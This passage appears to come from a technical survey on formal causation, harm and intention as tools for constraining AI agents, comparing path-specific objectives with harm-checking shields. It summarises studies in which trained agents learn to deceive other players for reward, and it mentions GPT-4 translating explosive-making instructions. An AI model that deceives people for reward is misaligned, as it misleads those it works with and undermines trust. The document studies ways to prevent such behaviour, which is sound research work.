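AC3 removes irrelevant details. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. If W is empty, AC2 is the "but for" test. Otherwise, it is the same test with some facts about the episode held fixed.

In the ice-cream example, let A = 1 if the agent pushes the person and R = 1 if the person ends up in the river, so that R = A. AC1 holds because the agent pushed the person and the person is in the river. AC2 holds without holding any other variable fixed, because the person would not be in the river if the agent hadn't pushed them. AC3 holds because the proposed cause, A = 1, involves only one variable.

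Now suppose a second walker intends to push the person if the agent doesn't. Let I = 1 if the walker has this intention, and B = 1 if the walker pushes, which happens when I = 1 and A = 0. The person ends up in the river if either the agent or the walker pushes. The agent pushes, so the walker doesn't.

| Run of the model | Agent pushes (A) | Walker pushes (B) | Person in river (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
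| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent doesn't push | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent doesn't push, B frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pushed the person into the river, but the "but for" test doesn't count the push as a cause, because the person would have ended up there anyway. The modified definition correctly counts it as a cause, since AC2 lets us freeze B at 0, its actual value, and the person then stays dry if the agent doesn't push. The walker's intention is not a cause, because if we set I to 0, the agent still pushes, and freezing other variables doesn't change the result.

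The earlier versions also let W take values it never had, subject to further conditions. Halpern describes a case where this gives the wrong answer. One man loads a gun for a second man, who doesn't fire it, and a third man shoots the prisoner with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death. Under the modified version it is not, because the prisoner would have died without the loading whichever actual facts are held fixed.

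### Verdicts that depend on the model

The verdict on the agent depends on including B in the model. Suppose the designer leaves B out and writes that the person ends up in the river if the agent pushes or the walker intends to. Changing A alone then makes no difference, whether or not we hold I fixed. The person stays out of the river only if we change both, so the cause is the push and the intention together, and the push is only part of it.

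Halpern finds the same pattern in a forest fire started by both lightning and a dropped match, and shows that adding variables for how the fire started turns parts of causes into causes. He considers this a strength, because including those variables indicates that the modeller cares about the mechanism. For a designer, it means a model without them can clear an agent that did the pushing, so a check should report parts of causes as well as causes.

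It should also do so for slow influence. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes only 50, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are.

Similarly, suppose a user's opinion hardens after 40 polarising posts and a recommender sends 50. Removing one post still leaves 49, so no single post is a cause. Any 11 posts together are a cause, because removing them leaves only 39. If the recommender had sent exactly 40, every post would have been a cause. A check limited to single posts would therefore flag the recommender that sent 40 but not the one that sent 50.

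Some verdicts look wrong even when the variables are sensible. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote, and the victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no danger without it.

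Halpern (2008) had already concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that structural equations alone can't settle such questions, and added a theory of what normally happens. In a later version by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, the imagined world used in AC2 must be at least as normal as the actual one. This excludes a world in which the assassin, contrary to his plan, poisons coffee that doesn't contain the antidote.

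But the second-walker case also relies on an imagined world in which someone acts contrary to plan, since in that world the walker intends to push but doesn't. To keep the right verdict, we have to rank leaving strangers alone as normal even for a person who meant to push them. People can dispute that ranking just as they can dispute the variables.

### Harm with a default utility

An outcome usually has many causes, and most of them harm nobody. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) models a car shared by a driver and an automatic driving assistant. The assistant brakes if the driver brakes or a detector signals an obstacle. Suppose there is an obstacle, the driver is distracted, and the detector fails. The car crashes, and the "but for" test identifies five causes: the obstacle, the distraction, the detector's failure to signal, the driver's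 failure to brake, and the assistant's failure to brake. To decide which of these harmed someone, we also need to know how good the outcome was and what to compare it with.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add both to the modified definition. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) from 0 to 1, and there is a default utility d, which is roughly what the person could reasonably expect. They also make causation contrastive, asking whether X = x rather than x′ caused outcome o rather than o′. An act X = x with outcome o harms a person if it meets two conditions:

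- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: For some alternative x′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′.

The act strictly harms the person if, for such an x′, it also meets a third condition:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have happened under x′ with nothing frozen.

Suppose being dry has a utility of 1, being in the river has a utility of 0, and the default is 1. The agent's push then harms the person even with the second walker present, because holding B at 0 gives a better outcome. The harm is strict, since the person would have been equally badly off if the walker had pushed instead.

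The default utility separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Beckers and colleagues discuss a diner who decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default includes a tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In countries where nobody expects a tip, the default doesn't include one and the diner does no harm, even though the causal model and the utilities are the same. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and regard this flexibility as an advantage.

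H3 matters when an act prevents something worse. In the main example, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, but Bob, the driver of the self-driving car, would need 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a fence instead, injuring Bob. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the other car, Bob would have been unhurt had it not steered. So steering harmed him, if the default is being unhurt. But if we hold nothing fixed, not steering would have given him a utility of 0, so the harm isn't strict. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

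Bob might reply that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If we add alerting him to the car's options and accept that he could have swerved in time, the car did strictly harm him. Applying the definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had and what each would have led to, though it can't settle that disagreement.

### Harm compared with a default action

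Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. It serves as a baseline, such as giving a patient no treatment. Let U be the person's utility, a the act, y the outcome and Y(ā) the outcome the same person would have had under the default action ā. The harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)},

where the sum is over the possible values y* of Y(ā). It is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting cases in which they would have been worse off as zero. Averaging h over the outcomes an act might have gives its expected harm before anyone performs it. Expected benefit has the same formula with the utilities swapped, and an act's expected gain over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

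An agent that maximises expected utility will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. A harm-averse agent instead maximises U − λh, where λ sets the extra weight on harm.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In an example by Richens and colleagues, Alice has an investment that will return $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return $80. An agent that penalises variance never chooses the certain $10, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large. A harm-averse agent takes the $10 once λ, the weight it gives to harm, is above about 12. It doesn't count market losses that Alice would have suffered anyway as harm.

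The default action can be as contentious as the default utility. Beckers and colleagues consider a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and whose patient has a rare, terrible reaction to the drug. They object that the obvious default is to follow the guidelines, which the doctor did, so the harm comes out as zero. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, one should compare it with no drug.

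### The theorem on agents that ignore harm

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the situation, the act and the outcome, as most rewards and human ratings do. They call an act strictly harmful if some other act has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. (Beckers and colleagues use "strict harm" in an unrelated sense.) Their Theorem 4 applies when a person's utility depends at least partly on the outcome for the default action and two others. They argue that, for any factual objective, the environment could then change so that an agent maximising the objective may choose a strictly harmful act, even if engineers retrain it in the changed environment.

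The proof relies on environments that have the same outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. In a simple version, an agent must choose between drugs A and B for a group of patients. Half of the patients would survive without treatment, and half would survive with either drug.

| Environment | Who survives on drug A | Expected harm of A | Expected harm of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those who would have survived untreated | 0 | 0.25 |
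| 2 | Those who would have died untreated | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In both environments, survival on drug B is independent of survival without treatment. The frequencies are the same in both environments, so a factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in each, and the drug it ranks higher is the more harmful choice in one of them.

The theorem shows that a bad environment exists, but not that one is likely. Its proof also depends on the agent choosing between the two non-default actions. An objective that rewarded only the default action would be an exception, because that action causes no harm compared with itself, but an agent with that objective would be useless.

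Richens and colleagues also give a more practical example, using a model fitted to trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. The average effect was greatest at 19.3 milligrams a day. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. The estimated reduction in harm depends on how the model assumes the same patient would respond to different doses.

### Two treatments under both definitions

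The two definitions give different results in another example from Richens and colleagues. Half the patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

Their model gives each patient three independent characteristics. Half the patients are robust and would survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 die if they are resistant and not robust, and patients on treatment 2 die if they are allergic.

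Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived untreated, so its counterfactual harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills such a patient when they are both robust and allergic, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, suppose the default utility is that of surviving and all three options are allowed. A death on treatment 1 is a harm if treatment 2 would have saved the patient, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A death on treatment 2 is a harm if the patient would have survived untreated or on treatment 1, which also gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The last four columns below give the harm before treatment and after a patient has died.

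| Treatment given | Die | Counterfactual harm, before | Counterfactual harm, after a death | Chance of harm under Beckers and colleagues, before | Chance of harm under Beckers and colleagues, after a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Someone choosing a treatment by counterfactual harm would prefer treatment 1, while someone using the definition by Beckers and colleagues would have no preference. The results differ because of which alternatives the model includes. If the only options are the treatment given and no treatment, the definition by Beckers and colleagues also gives 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

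*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an amount of harm, roughly how far the outcome falls below the default or the best alternative, whichever is lower. That amount wouldn't distinguish between the treatments here, because every harmful death has the same shortfall of 1.

Richens and colleagues argue that medicine normally measures harm against a placebo, not against the best possible drug for each patient. The placebo comparison seems right for deciding whether to approve a drug. But the family of a patient who died on treatment 1 might reasonably ask why the hospital didn't use treatment 2, and a comparison with the best possible drug is more useful for answering that question.

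### The second walker and the drowning soldier

The basic measure of counterfactual harm fails in the second-walker case. The second walker would have pushed if the agent hadn't, so the measured harm is 0. Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by counting harm only along chosen causal paths. Here, the designer would exclude the path that runs from the agent's act through the second walker's act, which leaves a harm of 1.

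They don't think any fixed choice of paths would always work. A thief who takes $1 from Bob, and so prevents another thief from taking $2, seems to harm Bob, but someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably doesn't harm the captive. The two cases have the same causal model, so the difference must come from which paths we consider relevant. Beckers and colleagues object that being free to choose the paths lets modellers tailor their results.

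Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts too many acts as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer's decision as harm.

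Counting only the direct path gives the intuitive answers that the push harms the person and that staying on the bank doesn't harm the soldier. But it also classifies shooting the captive as harm. Direct harm is a sensible starting point for an agent that pushes people, but the designer should decide separately how to treat acts that prevent something worse.

### From definition to procedure

To check a finished episode, the designer needs a causal model, a list of the options the agent had, and a default utility or action. It's best to fix all of these before the agent runs, so that nobody can adjust them to get a preferred verdict. The check for the definition by Beckers and colleagues could then work like this:

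1. Log the value of every variable in the model, including what other people did. In a simulator, log the random numbers too.
2. Find the noise values that fit the log. If several sets fit, weight them by probability and carry out the remaining steps for each.
3. Compare the outcome's utility with the default. If it is at least as high, there is no harm.
4. For each alternative act, rerun the model with nothing frozen, then with each set of other variables frozen at its logged values.
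5. If any rerun gives a better outcome, report harm, along with the alternative act and the frozen variables. For strict harm, also require that the same act with nothing frozen would have led to an outcome at least as good as the actual one.

In the second-walker case, the report would list "don't push" as the alternative and B as the frozen variable. A reviewer who thinks it's unfair to assume the walker would have held back can then challenge that assumption.

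Calculating counterfactual harm takes fewer runs. A single rerun with the default action for each set of noise values replaces steps 3 to 5, and the shortfall in utility is then averaged. A path is excluded by freezing the variables it passes through, or by using their logged values only where they feed into particular later variables.

The same check can screen acts in advance. For each candidate act, the system draws noise values, predicts the episode and checks the prediction as if it were a log. It averages the harm over many draws and rejects any act whose average exceeds a limit. A shield could use this test. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops shields for simulated cars and a method for assessing, after an accident, whether an agent acted intentionally.

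Screening by harm instead of causation would let Ward and colleagues' robotic surgeon operate. The patient had no chance without surgery, so operating has a counterfactual harm of zero. The definition by Beckers and colleagues is harder to apply. If the default is survival, a death during surgery counts as harm, because we can hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill the patient. Setting the default to death avoids this, but then not even a careless cut, or anything else the surgeon did, could count as harm.

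### Computational cost

With n other variables, there are 2ⁿ sets to freeze. The second-walker model needs only a few runs, but a model with 20 other variables would need about a million runs for each alternative act, and one with 30 would need about a billion.

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition. One rerun of the model can confirm a cause, given the right alternative and frozen set, but there is no known way to find these efficiently in every model. If a proposed cause has several variables, the check must also show that no smaller set of them passes the same test. The full problem is then DP-complete, where DP is the class of problems that combine a search for one kind of example with a proof that no example of another kind exists.

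The older definitions are harder to apply. Earlier work showed that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for the 2001 version and D₂ᴾ-complete for the 2005 version. These classes are one level higher in the standard hierarchy of computational difficulty, roughly because confirming a proposed answer can itself require a difficult search.

Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether an act caused harm is at least as hard as deciding whether it caused an outcome. They don't expect this to matter much, because they think models for questions of harm will have few variables, each with few possible values. Richens and colleagues disagree, because even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which nobody could check one by one. They derived a formula for counterfactual harm in that model.

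### When the model is uncertain

Both definitions depend on what would have happened to the same person under a different act. Experiments can't show this directly, for the same reason that they can't determine some path-specific effects. Richens and colleagues therefore suggest using an upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. In the treatment example, 50% of patients live untreated and 20% die when treated, so the probability that a patient would live untreated but die when treated is at most 20%. This puts the harm of each treatment between 0 and 0.2.

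A trial of any size would give the same range for both treatments. We could call treatment 2 more harmful only because we knew that it killed people through allergic reactions, whereas treatment 1 failed to work. Doctors might learn this from autopsies or from the chemistry of the drugs. Without such knowledge, a cautious screen would have to assign both treatments a harm of 0.2. As with path-specific effects, a simulator gives the right answer only if its assumptions about individual patients are correct.

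### What behaviour reveals about expected harm

An agent may also screen its own acts using a causal model it has learned. Its developers would then want to know how much harm it expects to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what developers can find out by watching the agent. The proofs assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. They also assume that the developers can see how often each decision leads to each outcome.

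Suppose an outcome is either a success or a failure. Let p be the probability of success under the default decision and q the probability under the decision the agent is considering. The harm that the agent expects from its decision must satisfy

max{0, p − q} ≤ expected harm ≤ min{p, 1 − q}.

The observations are compatible with internal models at both ends of this range. The formula printed in the paper is different and appears to be a mistake. Its lower bound is p + q − 1, which would mean that an agent expects a harm of 1 when both decisions always succeed, although harm is then impossible. The version above follows from the paper's definition of harm.

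For a medical AI choosing treatment 2, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, so the range is again 0 to 0.2. The AI might believe that none of the patients who die on the treatment would otherwise have lived, or that all of them would have, and its choices and their results would look the same either way. An observer can be certain that an agent expects to do some harm only if its decision succeeds less often than the default.

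An AI's behaviour in new situations can be just as uncertain. In another example from the paper, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments in patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. Its developers want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Several internal models fit all the training data, and which treatment is better for these patients depends on the model the AI has learned. It could expect treatment 1's success rate to be anywhere from 0.4 lower to 0.8 higher than treatment 0's, so its developers can't rule out either choice.

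Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows when the agent's model is also accurate in environments where experimenters have fixed some of the relevant variables. If the agent knows that some part of the environment has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

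## Choosing between the two approaches or combining them

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) compared a path-specific objective with a shield. They trained an agent on two small games in which it could gain by deceiving another player. Both methods stopped the deception, but in one game the path-specific agent learned nothing because its only source of reward was its influence on the other player.

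### Two deception games

In the war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its strength and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees that choice, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

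The signaller's best policy is to always defend, bluffing when it is weak. The target attacks only when it sees a retreat, so it never attacks, and the signaller averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. An honest signaller retreats when weak, is attacked, and averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

In the betting game, the signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2, all equally likely) and sends one of three signals. The target then bets on the number. The signaller gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it knows it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up, with 0 following 2. Sahbane and colleagues give no amounts, so suppose a right bet is worth 1 to the signaller and the wrong bet it sometimes prefers is worth 2. A signaller that lies whenever it would gain more by doing so then averages 1.1, compared with 1 for an honest one. The lies are rare enough that the target still does best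 to believe every signal.

Under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, the signaller deceives the target about a claim if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the signaller doesn't believe it. They infer beliefs from behaviour. A player believes a claim if it acts as it would if it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the claim was false.

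For the path-specific agent, they cut the arrow from the signal to the target's decision. The shield starts from a policy known to be safe. When training finds a better policy, the shield tests it for deception in every possible situation and adopts it only if it passes. The payoffs work out as follows, if the path-specific agent in the betting game signals at random:

| Training | War game: signaller's average | War game: target decides correctly | Betting game: signaller's average | Betting game: target decides correctly |
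|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2.9 | 90% | 1.1 | 90% |
| Path-specific objective | 2.8 | 100% | 0.4 | 33% |
| Shield | 2.8 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |

In the war game, cutting the arrow leaves the signaller with the point for the suitable move, so it learns to be honest. In the betting game, cutting the arrow leaves it with no reward, so it has no reason to prefer one signal to another. The path-specific agent isn't deceiving anyone, because it doesn't intend to cause a particular bet. But if a target believes its signals, the target will be wrong two times in three, compared with one time in ten if it believes the liar's.

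Honest reports and lies both travel along the arrow, so cutting it removes both. The shield tests for false beliefs, so it can separate the two. A designer could also solve this game by hiding from the signaller when a lie would benefit it, because honesty would then score 1 on average and constant lying 0.2.

The games are very small, with one time step and a target whose policy never changes, and Sahbane and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Their shield had to check two situations in the war game and six in the betting game, but a game with 30 independent yes-or-no facts would have about a billion situations. They suggest checking a random sample of them instead, which would weaken the guarantee. If a policy lies in one situation in a thousand, a thousand random checks would still miss the lie about 37% of the time. The shield also needs a safe policy to start from, and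 nobody knows how reliably it would find good policies in harder games.

### Five cases under both approaches

The table applies both approaches to variations on the ice-cream example. The default utility is being dry and unhurt, and the default action is leaving people alone. The last column applies Ward and colleagues' test of intention to an ordinary agent that maximises its return.

| What the agent does | Path-specific agent's reason to do it | Harm according to Beckers and colleagues | Counterfactual harm | Does an ordinary agent intend the harm? |
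|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes someone into the river to clear the short path | None | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Takes the long way and knocks over a cyclist it could have waited for | Saves time | Yes | 1 | No |
| Pushes someone whom a second walker would otherwise have pushed | None, though it may be indifferent | Yes | 0, or 1 without the path through the walker | Only if it didn't expect the walker to push |
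| Promises a passer-by ice cream for clearing the path, and the passer-by pushes someone | None | Yes | 1, or 0 along the direct path alone | Yes |
| Opens a gate upstream that is missing from the model, and the water sweeps someone away | None, if training overwrites the person's position in a world that includes the gate | Missed | Missed | Yes, if it knows what the gate does |

The approaches disagree about the cyclist because the agent gained nothing from the crash, so marking the cyclist's safety as delicate removes no gain. The law is often stricter than this. Ward and colleagues note that it also recognises indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance.

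*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses a well-known pair of cases that separates means from side effects. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it to a side track, where it would kill one man. In the "loop" version, the side track rejoins the main line before the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People generally find pulling the lever less acceptable in the loop version.

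A path-specific objective makes the same distinction. Suppose the designer marks the man's fate as delicate and uses not pulling as the baseline. The agent then scores every act as if nobody on the side track were hit. It pulls the lever in the ordinary version, but gains nothing by pulling it in the loop, where a trolley that misses the man goes on to hit the five. A harm check finds one death in both versions. However, the path-specific agent would also divert a trolley from one person towards five, because it ignores how much harm a side effect does, which a harm check can measure.

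With the second walker, what the agent does under a path-specific objective depends on the baseline. If the designer freezes the person's position at "path", the agent goes the long way. If the baseline is what would happen without the agent's interference, the walker pushes, the recorded position becomes "river", and the agent is indifferent between waiting and pushing. Beckers and colleagues describe a more serious case of the same kind. A military drone tries to bomb rebels who are about to attack a refugee camp, but bombs the refugees by mistake. The refugees would have died anyway, yet it seems clear that the drone harmed them. A path-specific objective helps little here because the drone had no bad incentive and was wrong about the facts.

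The passer-by case shows a problem with measuring harm along chosen paths. Richens and colleagues get the right answer for the second walker by excluding the path through the walker's act. But if a designer excluded every path through another person's choice, an agent that pays someone else to push would count as causing no harm. A path-specific objective avoids this problem because the agent gets no credit for a change in the person's position, no matter who causes it.

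But if the agent regularly shares its ice cream, passers-by might learn to clear the path before it arrives. The diagram has no arrow from today's action to today's push, so the single-agent test would find no incentive.

In the last case, if the gate is missing from the designer's diagram but present in the training simulator, the path-specific objective still works, because it overwrites the person's position however it changed. A harm check that reran the same simulator would work too. A check based on the diagram would find no act that could have kept the person dry, so it would attribute the fall to chance. If the simulator also omits the gate, the agent can't learn the trick in training but might learn it later from real rewards. Neither approach protects things nobody listed, such as the ducks on the river.

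### Definitions of intention

Intention connects the two approaches, because it involves both an agent's reasons and the effects of its acts. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent that does a intends to affect a set of variables O if, for some alternative a′ from a chosen reference set,

E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, O(a))].

The right-hand side is the utility of doing a′ with O held at the values a would have given it. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no proper subset satisfies the condition. An agent intends to affect a single variable if the variable belongs to such a set.

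In one example, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. The pay is worth 5 to him, impressing her is worth 3, and working itself is worth -1, for a total of 7. Compared with not working, which is worth 0, he intends both results, because not working would be worth 8 if he were guaranteed both but less than 7 if he were guaranteed only one. Compared with another job that pays the same and pleases his parents, which is worth 6 in total, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. Intention therefore depends on the reference set, just as a path-specific objective depends on its baseline.

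Whether an agent intends a harm depends on how the model divides events into variables. In the loop version of the trolley problem, if the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, they intend the death. The choice of variables also affects what designers should mark as delicate. Suppose the ice-cream agent's designer marks only drowning. No path runs from drowning to the reward, so the path-specific objective changes nothing and the agent keeps pushing people. The designer has to mark the person's position, because that is the means to the reward. A harm check, by contrast, can look at drowning directly.

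Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about a *particular* outcome only if it is the best of those the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender that shows addictive videos. Users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender an even higher reward. Under the older definition, the recommender intends people to watch only in the cases where they fall asleep, which it can't control. Ward and colleagues instead ask which outcomes, in which situations, gave the agent its reason to act. Under their definition, it intends people to watch only in the cases where its choice of video affects whether they do.

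Their proof that an agent's decision causes whatever the agent intends also shows that intended outcomes pass the stronger "but for" test. In the agent's own model, the outcome would not have happened under the alternative decision, even with no other variables held fixed. This is why an agent that knows about the second walker can cause the fall without intending it. The loss of Alice's car in Bob's garage fire is a counterexample to Carey's description of intention and actual causation as equivalent.

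### Whether "no incentive" means "no intention"

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a path-specific objective creates an agent that does not intend to influence the delicate state. This is true if the agent is optimal for the modified model, but an agent without that intention may still behave exactly like one that has it.

Carey distinguishes two kinds of intent that help to explain this. Intent is additive if the rejected option would have been at least as good as the chosen one if it had the same effect on the variable, which is the kind Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define. Intent is subtractive if the chosen option, without its effect on the variable, would have been no better than the rejected one.

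In the two-post recommender, post A gets a click with probability 0.5, and post B, which shifts opinions, gets one with probability 0.8. The table covers different assumptions about what would happen if each post had the other's effect on opinion.

| B without a shift | A with a shift | Control incentive on opinion | Additive intent | Subtractive intent | Path-specific agent shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
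| 0.3 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No | B |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes | A |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes | No | No | B |

The path-specific objective changes the agent's choice only when there is subtractive intent. In the second row, an ordinary agent intends to shift opinions in the additive sense and a path-specific agent doesn't, but both show post B, so the user ends up with the same opinion.

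The difference is also hard to test for. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which experimenters guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. If they guaranteed the shift in opinion in the second row, the ordinary agent would switch to A, whose click probability would then be 0.9, revealing that it had intended the shift. A path-specific agent with a frozen baseline would keep showing B, but one with a trusted-policy baseline would also switch to A, because the guaranteed shift would count as natural. The test would wrongly attribute an intention to this last agent, which can happen because Ward and colleagues prove the test correct only for agents that maximise a utility in the real environment.

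A trained agent may also have goals that its objective never gave it. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was later placed directly in front of one agent, the agent still ran to the end, so by their test it had not intended to get the coin. The reward gave it an incentive to get the coin, but it had learned a different goal. Similarly, an agent trained on a path-specific objective could learn a goal that includes changing the delicate state.

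Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4. When a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help. In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but Ward and colleagues suggest that it may instead have failed to recognise the instructions until the user mentioned C-4, or that the new wording may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm.

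### What each approach needs and what it misses

| | Path-specific objective | Harm check or shield |
|---|---|---|
| Needs to know | Which state is delicate, how it affects the reward and a baseline for it | What counts as harm, a default, the agent's options and their effects |
| When it acts | During training | During training, before each act or after the event |
| Cost in performance | All the reward that comes through the delicate state, including from welcome influence | The gap between the best policy and the best one that passes |
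| Main failures it misses | Side effects, unstable states, goals the training didn't intend | Harms nobody can define, slow influence, routes missing from its model |

The choice depends mostly on whether the designer can define the harm. People don't agree on how to rank political opinions, so a recommender is a good candidate for a path-specific objective, provided that opinions are fairly stable. A collision is easy to define, and a car can cause one as a side effect, so a shield suits a car better. If the agent's job is to inform people, cutting off its influence on them makes the agent useless, as in the betting game.

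How much performance is lost by using a path-specific objective varies a lot. Accuracy hardly changed in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, but the ice-cream agent lost nine-tenths of its reward.

Both approaches run into questions that no experiment can answer. Carey cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey points out that designers who want to use the agent's causal model may find it hard to extract from the agent's weights, and that the model need not show what the same person would have done under two different acts.

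A designer could settle for a measure that can be estimated from experiments. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure an agent's blame for an outcome by starting with how much more likely its act made the outcome than an alternative would have. They count a decrease as zero, and reduce the blame if the alternative would have been burdensome. This doesn't require knowing how any individual would have fared under both acts, but it misses harms to some people when benefits to others offset them. The treatment that cures 80% of patients and kills the rest scores zero for deaths compared with no treatment, even though 10% of patients die who would have lived without it.

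*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) raises another problem for checks that compare several options. Ranking the options in pairs by how many people each one harms can produce a cycle. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, for whom the drugs rank from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of patients do better on A than on B, two-thirds on B than on C, and two-thirds on C than on A. A shield can avoid the cycle by comparing every option with the same default.

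Designers can also apply a harm check to a system's settings instead of its individual acts. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) does this for a system that helps human experts classify things. The system causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with its help. The method looks for settings that keep the average harm below a limit chosen in advance.

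Checking logs for harm afterwards does not detect failed attempts. If the ice-cream agent lunges at the person and misses, nobody is harmed and the check finds nothing. A path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to lunge, and a shield that predicts the likely result of an action could block the attempt.

### A combined design

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) formalises a traditional moral rule that combines intention with causation. An act is permissible if it meets these conditions:

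- It isn't forbidden.
- Its net benefit exceeds a set threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect.
- The agent intends no bad effect.
- The harmful effects don't cause the good ones.

A path-specific objective partly meets the last two conditions, because it excludes benefits that come through the delicate state. It can't enforce the condition on net benefit, as shown by the agent that sacrifices five people to save one. A shield could enforce it if it counted benefits as well as harms.

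The designer can't combine the two simply by subtracting a harm penalty inside the path-specific objective. That objective scores the ice-cream agent as if the person were always on the path, so nobody ever lands in the river and the penalty for pushing is always zero. The harm has to come from a separate prediction in the unmodified model. An agent could then choose among acts like this:

1. Score each act with the delicate state held at its baseline.
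2. Take the act with the highest score and predict its effects in the unmodified model, where the person can fall in.
3. If the expected harm is above the limit, reject the act and test the one with the next highest score.
4. If no act passes, do something known to be safe, such as stopping.

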